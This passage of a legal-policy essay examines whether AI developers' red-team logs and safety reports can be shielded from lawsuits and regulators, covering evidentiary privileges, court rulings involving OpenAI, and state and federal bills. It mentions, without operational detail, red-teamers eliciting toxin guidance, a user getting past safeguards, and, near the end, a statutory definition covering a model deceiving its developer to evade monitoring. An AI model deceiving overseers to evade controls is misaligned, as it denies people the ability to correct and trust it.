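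Under a use restriction, the family's lawyers get the log, which contains the prompts, the failure rate and the names of the people who received the results. They can question those people under oath, and their expert can repeat the prompts and tell the jury what the model did. But they cannot offer the log itself as proof that the developer was careless. American courts already apply roughly the same rule to repairs made after an accident.

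Restrictions on how evidence can be used lead to arguments about why it is being offered. A plaintiff who cannot use the log to prove fault will offer it to prove causation, or to show that a repair was feasible. If an engineer testifies that nobody at the company had ever seen the failure, the judge must either let the family use the log to contradict her or leave the jury with a false impression. Even when the judge admits the log for a limited purpose and tells the jurors to ignore what it implies about fault, they may be unable to do so.

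The drafters would also have to decide whether "fault" includes recklessness. If it does not, the family can still use the log to seek punitive damages, which may be what the developer fears most. If it does, a company that knowingly launched a dangerous model gets the same protection as one that made an honest mistake.

A use restriction can encourage testing even if it has gaps. In the earlier worked example, testing was worthwhile if the developer's chance of paying, with the flaw on record, was below 50%. A restriction that cut that chance from 90% to 45% would be enough, even if it left the family with some leads. A full privilege might cut it to 30%, but in that example the further reduction would lead to no additional testing and would deprive the family of evidence.

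A use restriction covers only the people and purposes that the legislature names, so it can keep a document from a jury while leaving an agency free to act on it. Moran's bill would also bar federal, state and local authorities from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. They could still use it to prevent or reduce a risk to national security or public safety, and to check that the developer had obeyed the reporting rules.

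| | Full privilege | Use restriction limited to fault | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the plaintiff's lawyers see the document? | No, though they usually learn that it exists | Yes | Not the report; usually the underlying test log |
| Can it prove fault at trial? | No | No | Not the report |
| Can it prove causation? | No | Yes | Not the report |
| Can the developer use it as a defence? | Yes, by giving up the privilege | Depends on the drafting | Apparently not, since the bar has no exception for the developer |
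| Are regulators bound? | Usually | Only if the statute covers them | Yes, with exceptions for urgent risks and for the reporting duty itself |

### Facts and analysis

A narrower rule would protect only the company's assessment of a danger, not the underlying facts. American law already makes this distinction for communications with lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company could withhold what its employees had told its lawyers, but that the privilege did not cover the underlying facts. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) explains that opposing lawyers can therefore question an AI company's employees about a flaw in a model, even if the employees know of it only from a privileged report.

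In the tester's case, such a rule would still let a court see the transcripts, their dates and the model version, but it would protect the severity rating, the suggested fix and the advice to delay the launch.

The line between fact and analysis is easier to draw for most physical products than for AI models. A cracked bolt exists whether or not an engineer writes a memo about it, but a red-team transcript exists only because a tester had a theory about the model's weaknesses and wrote a prompt to test it. The model's reply is a fact about the model, while the choice of prompt reflects the tester's analysis. The reply means little without the prompt, and disclosing both reveals the finding.

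In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit brought by authors in federal court in California, the plaintiffs' lawyers had questioned ChatGPT about their clients' books. OpenAI wanted the prompts and outputs, including those that had not helped the plaintiffs. In August 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín held that the prompts had strong protection from disclosure because they reflected the lawyers' opinions about how to question the chatbot. The plaintiffs had to hand over the prompts behind the examples in their complaint, but not the unsuccessful ones. The ruling concerned lawyers preparing a lawsuit, so it does not protect an engineer's prompts, but the reasoning that a prompt contains its writer's judgement applies just as well to an engineer.

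Failure rates mix facts and analysis too. A score such as GPT-4o's 73.5% depends on which questions the testers chose and what they counted as a failure. If the company uses a second model to grade the answers, each grade is both a machine's output, like a log entry, and an assessment of danger. *Operational Agency* classes internal risk scores as factual, but a developer could argue that a score is an analyst's opinion produced by software.

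A legislature could avoid some of these disputes by giving plaintiffs access to the model. Developers would have to keep a copy of every version they release, and a plaintiff's expert would run new tests while the company's own prompts stayed confidential. This would be expensive for plaintiffs, because if the company's automated tools needed 100,000 attempts to find a flaw, an outside expert might need as many to find it again. A new test also cannot show what the company knew before the injury.

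A rule that protects analysis but not facts would leave dated transcripts available to courts. A dated transcript of a failure is good evidence that the company knew about it, so the rule would do little to reassure a developer deciding whether to run a risky test. It would do more to reassure an employee deciding whether to write a frank memo about the results, because courts would treat most of the memo as analysis.

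### The self-critical analysis privilege

American courts have considered a similar idea, called the "self-critical analysis" privilege, for more than fifty years. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death. The plaintiff asked for the minutes of meetings at which the hospital's staff had reviewed the case. A federal judge in Washington refused, writing that "confidentiality is essential to effective functioning of these staff meetings". He reasoned that doctors would not criticise each other's work candidly if a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote them, and that future patients would suffer as a result. A plaintiff with an exceptional need could still get the minutes.

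Some federal judges extended the idea to other self-examinations, such as employers' reviews of their hiring practices, while others rejected it. Under a common version of the test, judges considered whether the document came from a critical self-analysis, whether the public had a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and whether disclosure would reduce that flow. Courts later also required that the company had intended to keep the document confidential and had done so.

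A red-team report could plausibly meet all these conditions except the one about reducing the flow of information, which depends on how developers respond to the threat of disclosure.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on the self-critical analysis privilege, but it refused to recognize a closely related privilege in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). Rosalie Tung, a business professor, complained of discrimination after the university denied her tenure, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law demanded her file and those of five male colleagues. The university wanted a privilege for the confidential reviews in those files, arguing that scholars would be less honest about each other if the agency could read their reviews.

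The justices unanimously refused. Congress had extended the discrimination law to universities without creating such a privilege, and the justices were reluctant to create one when Congress had already weighed the competing interests. They added that evidence of discrimination was likely to be "tucked away in peer review files". They also doubted the university's prediction about candour, because while some reviewers might write more cautiously, others might support their opinions with specific examples. A developer asking for a privilege would meet similar objections. The best evidence of what it knew is likely to be in its safety files, and a tester who expects a hostile reader may write a more careful report.

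*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) is closer to AI testing because it concerned physical safety. An injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee meetings from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the company to produce them. The judges held that the self-critical analysis privilege, even if it existed, would not cover routine safety reviews that a company carried out voluntarily before an accident.

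The judges' main reason was that companies have many other motives to review safety, most obviously to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits. They thought companies would rarely give up such reviews just because an opponent might read them, and saw little sign that companies expected the reviews to stay confidential. They distinguished these reviews from investigations after an accident. In 2000 the same court said it had still not recognised the privilege.

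Testing a model before launch looks much more like the safety committee's meetings in *Dowling* than the review of a patient's death in *Bredice*. A developer would have a better argument for protecting an internal inquiry into why its chatbot had encouraged a particular user to harm himself. But the safe harbour proposals are mainly meant to encourage tests that find dangers before anyone is hurt, and the judges in *Dowling* thought protection was least necessary for reviews at that stage.

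Some writers on AI share the court's view of the incentives. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documenting safety work can reduce a developer's exposure to liability. The law firm DLA Piper similarly wrote in its response to NTIA that accountability measures show "diligent governance". This argument is more persuasive for routine tests than for a study of a suspected flaw that the company may be unable to fix.

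The *Dowling* judges had no data on how many safety reviews companies would abandon, and the *Bredice* judge had none on how candid doctors would be. They relied on common sense about incentives and reached different results, partly because they were considering different kinds of review. Developers that want courts to create a new privilege must show that it is needed. Evidence that named companies had cancelled specific tests because of lawsuits would help them, but a company that provided such evidence would probably hurt its own defence.

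In California, where the Raines are suing, the legislature would have to create any privilege for AI testing. The state's Evidence Code does not let judges create privileges, and in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) an appeals court rejected the self-critical analysis privilege for that reason.

### Why a state privilege may not be enough

If California created such a privilege, its own courts would apply it, but a developer with users across the country can face lawsuits in any state and in federal court. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, state law governs privilege in a federal civil case when it also governs the claim, as it does in most suits over injuries. If federal law governs the claim, federal courts decide for themselves which privileges to recognise.

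The new privilege would therefore probably protect a test log in a federal wrongful-death case under California law. It would not bind a federal judge hearing a securities fraud claim by investors who say the company misled them about safety. Many cases combine federal and state claims, and federal courts then usually apply federal privilege law to evidence relevant to both. In *Agster v. Maricopa County* (2005), the Ninth Circuit ordered the release of a medical review of a prisoner's death even though Arizona law protected it, because the family's suit included a federal civil rights claim.

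A state use restriction could be weaker still in federal court. Federal judges generally apply federal rules on admissibility even when state law governs the claim, and the exception in Rule 501 covers only privileges. If a state statute lets the plaintiff see a log but not show it to the jury, federal judges might treat that restriction as an ordinary rule of evidence that they need not follow.

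One unprotected case can weaken the protection in others. If investors obtain a test log and offer it at a public trial, families suing in state court can read about it. A cautious developer deciding whether to run a test would therefore have to plan for the least protective court where someone might sue.

Congress could solve this by passing a statute that binds both state and federal courts. It has already done so for road safety data. The federal government pays states to improve hazardous roads, but to qualify they must first identify the hazards, and they feared that crash victims would use their lists in court. Congress then barred safety data compiled for the programme from discovery and from evidence in damages suits. Ignacio Guillen, whose wife had died at an intersection in Washington State, challenged the statute after the county refused to give him its accident records. In *Pierce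 County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it as a valid use of Congress's power over interstate commerce. The justices accepted that Congress could reasonably expect officials to collect better information if doing so did not expose them to more lawsuits.

The road statute is the best precedent for a federal shield for AI testing, because Congress adopted it to correct the same kind of incentive. But the Supreme Court read it narrowly. If the sheriff collected an accident report for police work, the victim could still get it from the sheriff, even if the road department held a protected copy. At an AI developer, by contrast, the same team may run a test to decide on a launch, satisfy a customer and prepare a report for the government, so a court would have trouble deciding why the log was created. Moran's bill would resolve the doubt against the developer by protecting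 only material that has no purpose besides the protected one.

### Running tests through lawyers

Developers have no privilege of their own, but they can try to use attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Writing before any court had ruled directly on red-teaming, Eichen and colleagues thought the privilege would probably cover tests that lawyers direct in order to advise on legal compliance, but warned that there were "no guarantees".

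Most courts ask whether the main purpose of a communication was legal or commercial. Testing a hiring tool for bias so that a lawyer can advise on discrimination law has a clear legal purpose, but testing a model's general performance does not, even if the developer copies a lawyer into the emails. Eichen and colleagues therefore recommend separate testing programmes for the business and the lawyers, each with its own testers and outside contractors. They follow the example of the retailer Target, which ran parallel investigations into a data breach and kept the lawyers' investigation privileged in the litigation that followed.

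Separate paperwork does not always keep a report out of court. After a breach at Capital One, the bank's law firm began supervising a security company that the bank already employed. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over the resulting report. He concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway for business reasons, and noted that it had shared the report with dozens of employees and four regulators. An AI developer would find it even harder to argue that it tested a model before launch only because a lawyer asked it to.

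OpenAI's privilege claims have let courts consider AI tests specifically. In New York, where authors and publishers are suing it over copyright, OpenAI tried to withhold a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs. It said that employees and lawyers had written the prompts after its in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance. On 1 October 2025, the court ruled that the spreadsheet was an ordinary business document. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* reports that the spreadsheet had no label marking it as privileged or confidential and no comments from the lawyers. Two entries suggesting that someone contact the lawyers were not enough to make it privileged.

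The ruling is discouraging for developers because copyright compliance is a legal subject, while a spreadsheet of prompts about suicide or explosives would usually have less to do with legal advice. But the court relied partly on defects that a careful company can fix. Favro advises companies to label such documents and state their legal purpose in a sentence when creating them, but warns against employees using the label for everything.

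OpenAI had also withheld emails and messages about model training, technical risks and safety, and the court ordered it to produce most of them. One exchange was not privileged because employees considered ignoring legal advice without saying what the advice was. The court let OpenAI withhold passages that repeated its lawyers' advice, including some on model safety. It rejected a blanket claim of privilege over a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up at its general counsel's direction, and judged the messages one by one.

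OpenAI did better in a later dispute over internal conversations about deleting pirated books it had collected for training. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose them, reasoning in part that it had put its good faith in question by denying that it infringed copyright wilfully. In February 2026, the court ruled that OpenAI did not have to hand them over. Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies*, called this reassuring for companies that want to keep their legal advice private while reducing the risk of maximum damages. A developer accused of recklessness in a safety case will similarly want to say that it acted in good faith without revealing what its lawyers told it about the danger. However, the decision does not make a developer's test results privileged.

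The larger problem with running tests through lawyers is that the precautions that strengthen a privilege claim tend to make the tests less useful. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to show the results to as few people as possible, generally only those who deal with the legal risks. Engineers working on the next model may therefore never hear about a flaw the tests found. Showing the results to a regulator can destroy the privilege, sometimes for related documents too, so the safest course is to disclose nothing or only a high-level summary. A developer that follows this advice will publish less detailed system cards.

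A statute could protect documents without rewarding this secrecy. Under Moran's bill, for instance, a developer could send privileged material to the Secretary of Commerce without losing the privilege.

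## Laws and bills that reduce liability for developers who test or publish

Legislators have shown more interest in limiting developers' liability than in keeping their test results out of court. Under the measures below, a developer avoids some or all liability if it looks for dangers, publishes what it knows, or has an outside body certify its model. California's and New York's transparency laws require some of the same publications but don't protect developers from liability.

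### Texas: a defence for violations found by red-teaming

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, does business there, or makes a product that Texans use. For private companies, it bans a short list of intentional acts, such as developing a system to encourage suicide. Only the state can enforce it. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

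A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", through other people's feedback, or by following state guidelines. The protection also covers violations found through an internal review if the defendant substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

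This clause does not require a company to repair anything. Read literally, it would let a company find a violation in a red-team exercise, leave it in place and owe no penalty. Even a letter from the attorney general might count as feedback from a "person who believes a violation has occurred". A court would probably resist readings that make the penalties pointless. Under a separate provision, however, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent another.

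The defence offers limited protection because the Act punishes intent, and a company that set out to encourage suicide, for example, would already know that without red-teaming. Tests before launch also carry little risk under the Act, because the attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. The defence might help a company that learns after launch that one of its teams built a system with a prohibited intent.

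It also does not protect developers from lawsuits like the Raines', since it applies only when the state sues under the Act. Their claims for negligence and defective design would go ahead, with the test log as evidence. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can also demand a system's performance metrics and known limitations, which gives the state access to some test results.

According to an analysis for the Texas Legislature, the bill was meant to protect safety, rights and privacy while encouraging the safe advancement of AI. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe it as a bargain that combines a narrow list of intentional harms with wider powers to investigate. However, a defence against rare penalties may give a company little reason to run an expensive test.

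### Colorado: a defence that never took effect

Colorado included a stricter version of this defence in its 2024 AI Act. The Act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The defence suited this law better because a company could break the rule without meaning to, and a test could reveal it.

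The defence applied when the attorney general sued. According to IRMI, the company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of red-teaming or feedback it had encouraged, among other means. It also had to follow NIST's framework or another recognised one (Rice 2026, *SB 189*). Suppose a developer tested its hiring tool, found that it rejected older applicants too often, and retrained it. The developer could then use the test as part of its defence, though it would also have had to report the discrimination to the attorney general.

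No company ever used this defence. Governor Jared Polis had signed the Act with reservations about its effect on innovation, and legislators delayed it until June 2026. On 14 May 2026 he signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law removed the defence, the duty of care and the annual impact assessments required of deployers. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers the loss of the defences less significant than it appears. Companies have less need of the defence now that the duty is gone, but Colorado no longer requires those assessments and does not specifically reward red-teaming.

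The replacement law gives companies 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), the right to cure lasts until 2030 and excludes knowing or repeated violations. A red-team finding helped a company establish a defence under the 2024 Act, but under the new law the same finding might show that the violation was knowing, in which case the company would lose its chance to cure it.

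Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the two words should refer to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That definition would protect a company that tested and then fixed what it found. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned that a lawsuit by xAI might delay the new law, but as of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the date it applies.

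### The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for disclosure

The Texas and Colorado defences apply only against the state. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025, would also protect developers from claims by injured people. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a transparency mandate.

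The bill covers AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use to serve clients. If a radiologist's AI tool missed a tumour, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer, provided that the developer had published two documents before release and kept them up to date. One is a model card, which describes the model's training data, test methods, performance and limitations. The other is the model specification, which contains the instructions that set the model's intended behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes.

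The immunity would override state law, but it would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It also would not cover use outside professional services, so it would not have affected the Raines' case.

Developers would have to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode". A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused, which gives it a strong reason to publish a flaw it has found. But the 30 days start only when it discovers the flaw, so a developer that runs fewer tests has fewer deadlines to meet. A patient trying to prove that the developer missed a deadline would need its internal records to show when it discovered the flaw.

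*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity". In her account, the bill sets predictable standards and gives professionals the information to choose their tools, while they remain responsible for their own advice. This approach works best for flaws that a professional can guard against. A radiologist who knows that a tool performs badly on scans from older machines can check those scans herself. If the model card reports only an overall error rate, she cannot tell which answers are wrong, and only the developer can fix the model.

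The bill's standard for model cards also depends partly on the cards of "industry peers", so if all the major developers test little, a card with little detail may meet it.

In spring 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) listed no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

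### California's SB 813: a shield that disappeared

California's SB 813 originally contained the broadest of these liability shields, but the version that became law in September 2026 apparently has none. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence against any suit for personal injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct.

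Supporters wanted experts to set safety standards because legislators could not keep up with the technology, and developers who volunteered would get the defence in return. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argued that this was better than letting litigation shape the rules, since developers would know in advance what was expected of them. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

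The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2025), criticised the defence as "near total immunity" and noted that it would protect companies using a certified product as well as its developer. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but still puts the cars on the road. One kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot sue the company or the developer. The analysis also predicted that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for customers, and that certified developers would have little reason to look for new dangers.

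The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary. It said a developer that meets a good standard can already cite it in court as evidence of care, and if the standard is poor, injured people should not lose their case because of it. A coalition of advocacy groups wanted the state to regulate AI like other dangerous products instead. Industry groups also opposed the bill, partly because they thought it gave companies too little say over the standards.

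In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. This was a larger concession than it may seem, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove a lack of care. Admissible evidence against the presumption, such as a red-team log showing an unrepaired flaw, would have defeated it.

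The presumption did not last either. In January 2026 the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no liability protection among the bill's provisions, although its cost estimate still mentioned the presumption. TechNet, an industry group, now objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". By July the bill proposed a commission to write voluntary standards for AI auditors. Amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) made the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a suit over harm, which is close to the position the Consumer Attorneys had taken from the start.

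Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for verification organisations and a companion law that creates a registry of auditors, but does not mention a liability defence. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance warned of a separate Californian audit regime.

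### Illinois SB 3444: a shield for the largest disasters

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

The shield applies only to "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either by contributing to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

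To qualify, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarising its test results and what it did about the risks. It must also not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Instead of publishing these documents, a developer that already has a similar protocol can agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

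These conditions are less strict than they appear. The protocol must summarise the developer's tests, but the bill sets no minimum for them. A developer has to follow its protocol "prior to the release", so it would not lose the shield merely because it monitored the model poorly afterwards. It need not publish anything for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or critical risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated. A test that revealed a new danger would end that exemption, which gives the developer a small reason not to run it.

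The liability protection also applies only to very large losses. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon that seriously injured 90 people, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, but if it seriously injured 110, they would have to prove recklessness or intent.

Ramakrishnan's point about limited assets implies that liability already does little to deter disasters that no developer could pay for, so the state might sensibly give up some liability for them in return for published safety plans. But developers could pay for many disasters above the threshold. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for $2 billion of damage, and the prospect of paying might make it more careful.

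OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described this as a change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reported that critics found the measure unusually permissive. Anthropic opposed the bill, although it could have benefited from the same shield. OpenAI later disavowed the shield. By July, both companies had publicly backed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to commission yearly audits. The governor signed SB 315 that month.

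On 22 May the Illinois senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee, the last action listed on the General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) page.

### When the test itself could be a crime

Developers who test for child sexual abuse material risk prosecution for the test itself, in addition to any later suit from someone the product has harmed. Good motives are generally not a defence. A red-teamer who gets an image model to produce such a picture may have committed a crime by making it, and a developer that searches its training data may find that it possesses illegal images.

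The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would have NIST write voluntary practices for finding and removing abuse images in training data. Developers that followed them would get limited protection from liability. Because the bill concerns data, it would not clearly protect someone who prompts a finished model to see what it will produce.

The British government proposed a defence for that second kind of test in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection groups to check whether a model can generate abuse images, and the testers would not commit an offence by doing so. Without such a defence, developers have to test indirectly, for instance by checking separately whether a model will produce sexual images and whether it will produce realistic images of children. Those results may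 not predict what the model does when a user combines the two. The main objections are that the tests create illegal images and that a bad actor could pose as a tester, which is a good reason to limit the defence to people the government has approved.

Of these measures, the British defence is the most closely tied to testing. It removes an obstacle that prevents testing, without taking away any claim from people the model later harms. The Texas Act could not do this, because its red-team defence covers only the Act's own civil penalties and does not change the criminal law.

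| Measure | Who is protected, and for what | What it blocks | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Act | Anyone who finds a violation through red-teaming, other tests or feedback | Liability to the state under the Act | No effect on private suits | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Developers and deployers that find and cure a violation and follow a risk framework | Liability to the state under the Act | Uncured violations | Repealed before it took effect |
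| RISE Act | Developers of tools for professionals that publish a model card, a specification and known flaws | Civil liability for the tool's errors | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, late updates | Introduced June 2025, no further action listed |
| SB 813, first version | Anyone sued over a certified model or application | Liability for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Signed September 2026, after legislators had dropped the defence |
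| SB 3444 | Frontier developers that publish a protocol and a test report | Liability for critical harms | Intent, recklessness | In committee since May 2026 |
| PROACTIV AI Data Act | Developers that screen training data for abuse images | Some liability connected with the screening | Does not clearly cover prompting a model | Introduced 2025 |
| UK testing defence | Developers and child protection groups that ministers authorise | Prosecution for making abuse images in a test | Unauthorised tests | Proposed November 2025 |

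### How a recklessness exception affects internal warnings

The RISE Act and SB 3444 both withdraw protection from reckless developers. This exception is easy to defend, because few people would want to protect a company that knew of a grave danger and ignored it, but it also changes what a plaintiff has to prove.

If a diagnostic tool misses tumours in scans from older machines, a patient suing under ordinary negligence can win by showing that a reasonable developer would have tested such scans, even if this one never did. Under the RISE Act, the patient would have to prove recklessness, which depends on what the developer knew. The best proof is usually a warning that an employee wrote and a manager received. Without such a warning, the developer will probably keep its immunity.

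A liability shield that developers earn by publishing required documents can strengthen their incentive not to test. In the earlier worked example, a developer saved $3.2 million by not testing for a possible flaw. Suppose a shield cuts its chance of paying for the harm from 30% to 2% if there is no record that it knew of the flaw, and from 90% to 50% if there is one. (These figures are also invented.) Not testing now costs it 0.2 × 0.02 × $100 million, or $0.4 million. Testing and repairing costs $1 million + 0.2 × ($5 million + 0.5 × $40 million), or $6 million. Both options cost the developer less than before, but it now saves $5.6 million by not testing.

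Most of that change comes from protecting the developer when it knows nothing. Even if a repair removed all risk of having to pay, testing would still cost $2 million, five times as much as not testing. If the developer could earn the shield only by running this particular test, not testing would cost $6 million, as it did without a shield, and testing would be cheaper whenever the chance of paying afterwards was below 50%. But SB 3444 lets developers choose their own tests, and the RISE Act mainly expects them to keep up with their competitors.

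A tester who has found a flaw must still decide whether to write it down. The shield does not always make silence more attractive, because it also reduces what the company can expect to pay if the memo comes out. The motive for silence depends on how much the memo would raise the plaintiff's chance of winning. If the patient could prove negligence from public evidence 60% of the time, a memo that raised this to 90% would add 30 percentage points. With the shield, the same memo might add 48 points by raising the chance from 2% to 50%. But if the patient's chance without the memo was only 30%, the memo would add 60 points under negligence, more than with the shield. The exception therefore strengthens the motive for silence mainly in cases the plaintiff could have won without the company's records.

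The law already limits how much a company can gain from silence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats people as potentially reckless if they know facts that would make the danger obvious to someone else in their position. A manager who hears about the missed tumours in a meeting and asks for no report may meet that definition. A written warning also helps the defence if the company acted on it promptly, but it helps less if the repair only partly works or if managers launched without waiting for it.

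The California committee made a related argument about SB 813, predicting that companies using certified products would avoid examining the dangers so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. This is less convincing for a shield that only intentional misconduct can defeat, because a company can know about a risk without intending the harm. In the committee's own example, the company knew its cars were unsafe and the family still could not sue. Under such a broad shield, a company would have little reason to fear a written warning or to act on one.

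Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 has become law, so nobody can observe how developers would respond to them. If a legislature tried to protect frank warnings by restricting their use as evidence of recklessness as well as carelessness, few plaintiffs could defeat the liability shield, and it would protect almost everyone who published the right documents.

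## Confidential reporting of dangers to governments and other developers

A developer that finds a danger can warn officials or competitors without telling the public. The liability shields in the RISE Act and SB 3444 would depend on publishing documents, which is sometimes unwise, for instance if the finding is a set of prompts that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. A legislature could instead protect developers that report a finding in confidence, though this would not cover a developer that keeps its test results to itself.

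Suppose red-teamers discover before launch that a model can guide an untrained person through making a toxin. The developer adds safeguards, sends a short report to a government agency and warns two competitors whose models may have the same ability. A year later, someone gets past the safeguards and poisons several people, whose families sue.

If the law protects a developer's report of a danger only from public release, a journalist cannot get it through a freedom-of-information request. But the agency that receives it can still use it to penalise the developer, and people suing the developer can ask for the developer's copy in discovery. A stronger law could stop agencies from using the report in enforcement, keep it out of private lawsuits, or both. With no protection, anyone can request the report, which is a dated record of what the developer knew.

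The families could demand the test log whether or not the developer had warned anyone. The developer's report adds to their evidence mainly if it contains something the log does not, such as an estimate of how many people someone could hurt with the model's help.

### A framework for sharing findings

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal. Developers would tell the government how they build and deploy their models, what risks and harms they have found, and what they have done about them. Other developers and independent experts would also learn about the risks and countermeasures, but not about commercially sensitive matters such as training methods. The reports would cover red-team results, dangerous capabilities and near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not.

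A developer would receive other companies' findings only if it contributed its own. In a voluntary version of the scheme, each company might also pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith.

Kolt and colleagues list legal liability among the obstacles to reporting. A report could expose a developer to more lawsuits, and a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. To address the risk of lawsuits, Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework", modelled on environmental and financial regulation. They suggest it only for the version of the scheme that the government imposes by regulation. Companies could not create it by agreement.

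The phrase "arising from participation" might only bar lawsuits over the report itself, such as one by a business customer if the report revealed its secrets. Or it might stop the poisoning victims' families from using the report to prove negligence, which is what the developer in the example would care about. Neither reading would do much to reduce the deterrent to testing, because plaintiffs could still obtain the log.

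For a voluntary scheme, the paper proposes anonymity to protect developers' reputations. The government would know who had sent a damaging report, but competitors and experts would not. The paper concedes that readers may be able to guess the sender from the tests described. Anonymity would not help much in court, where a plaintiff can ask the developer for every report it has filed.

A warning creates evidence against the competitors that receive it. If one of them ignores a warning about toxins and its model later helps a poisoner, the victims can show that the company knew of the danger. This gives companies a reason to act on warnings, but it may make cautious legal departments reluctant to let them join a reporting scheme.

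### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition covers little of what red-teamers find. An incident usually has to involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The discovery about toxins would therefore not count as an incident until someone used the model to cause a disaster.

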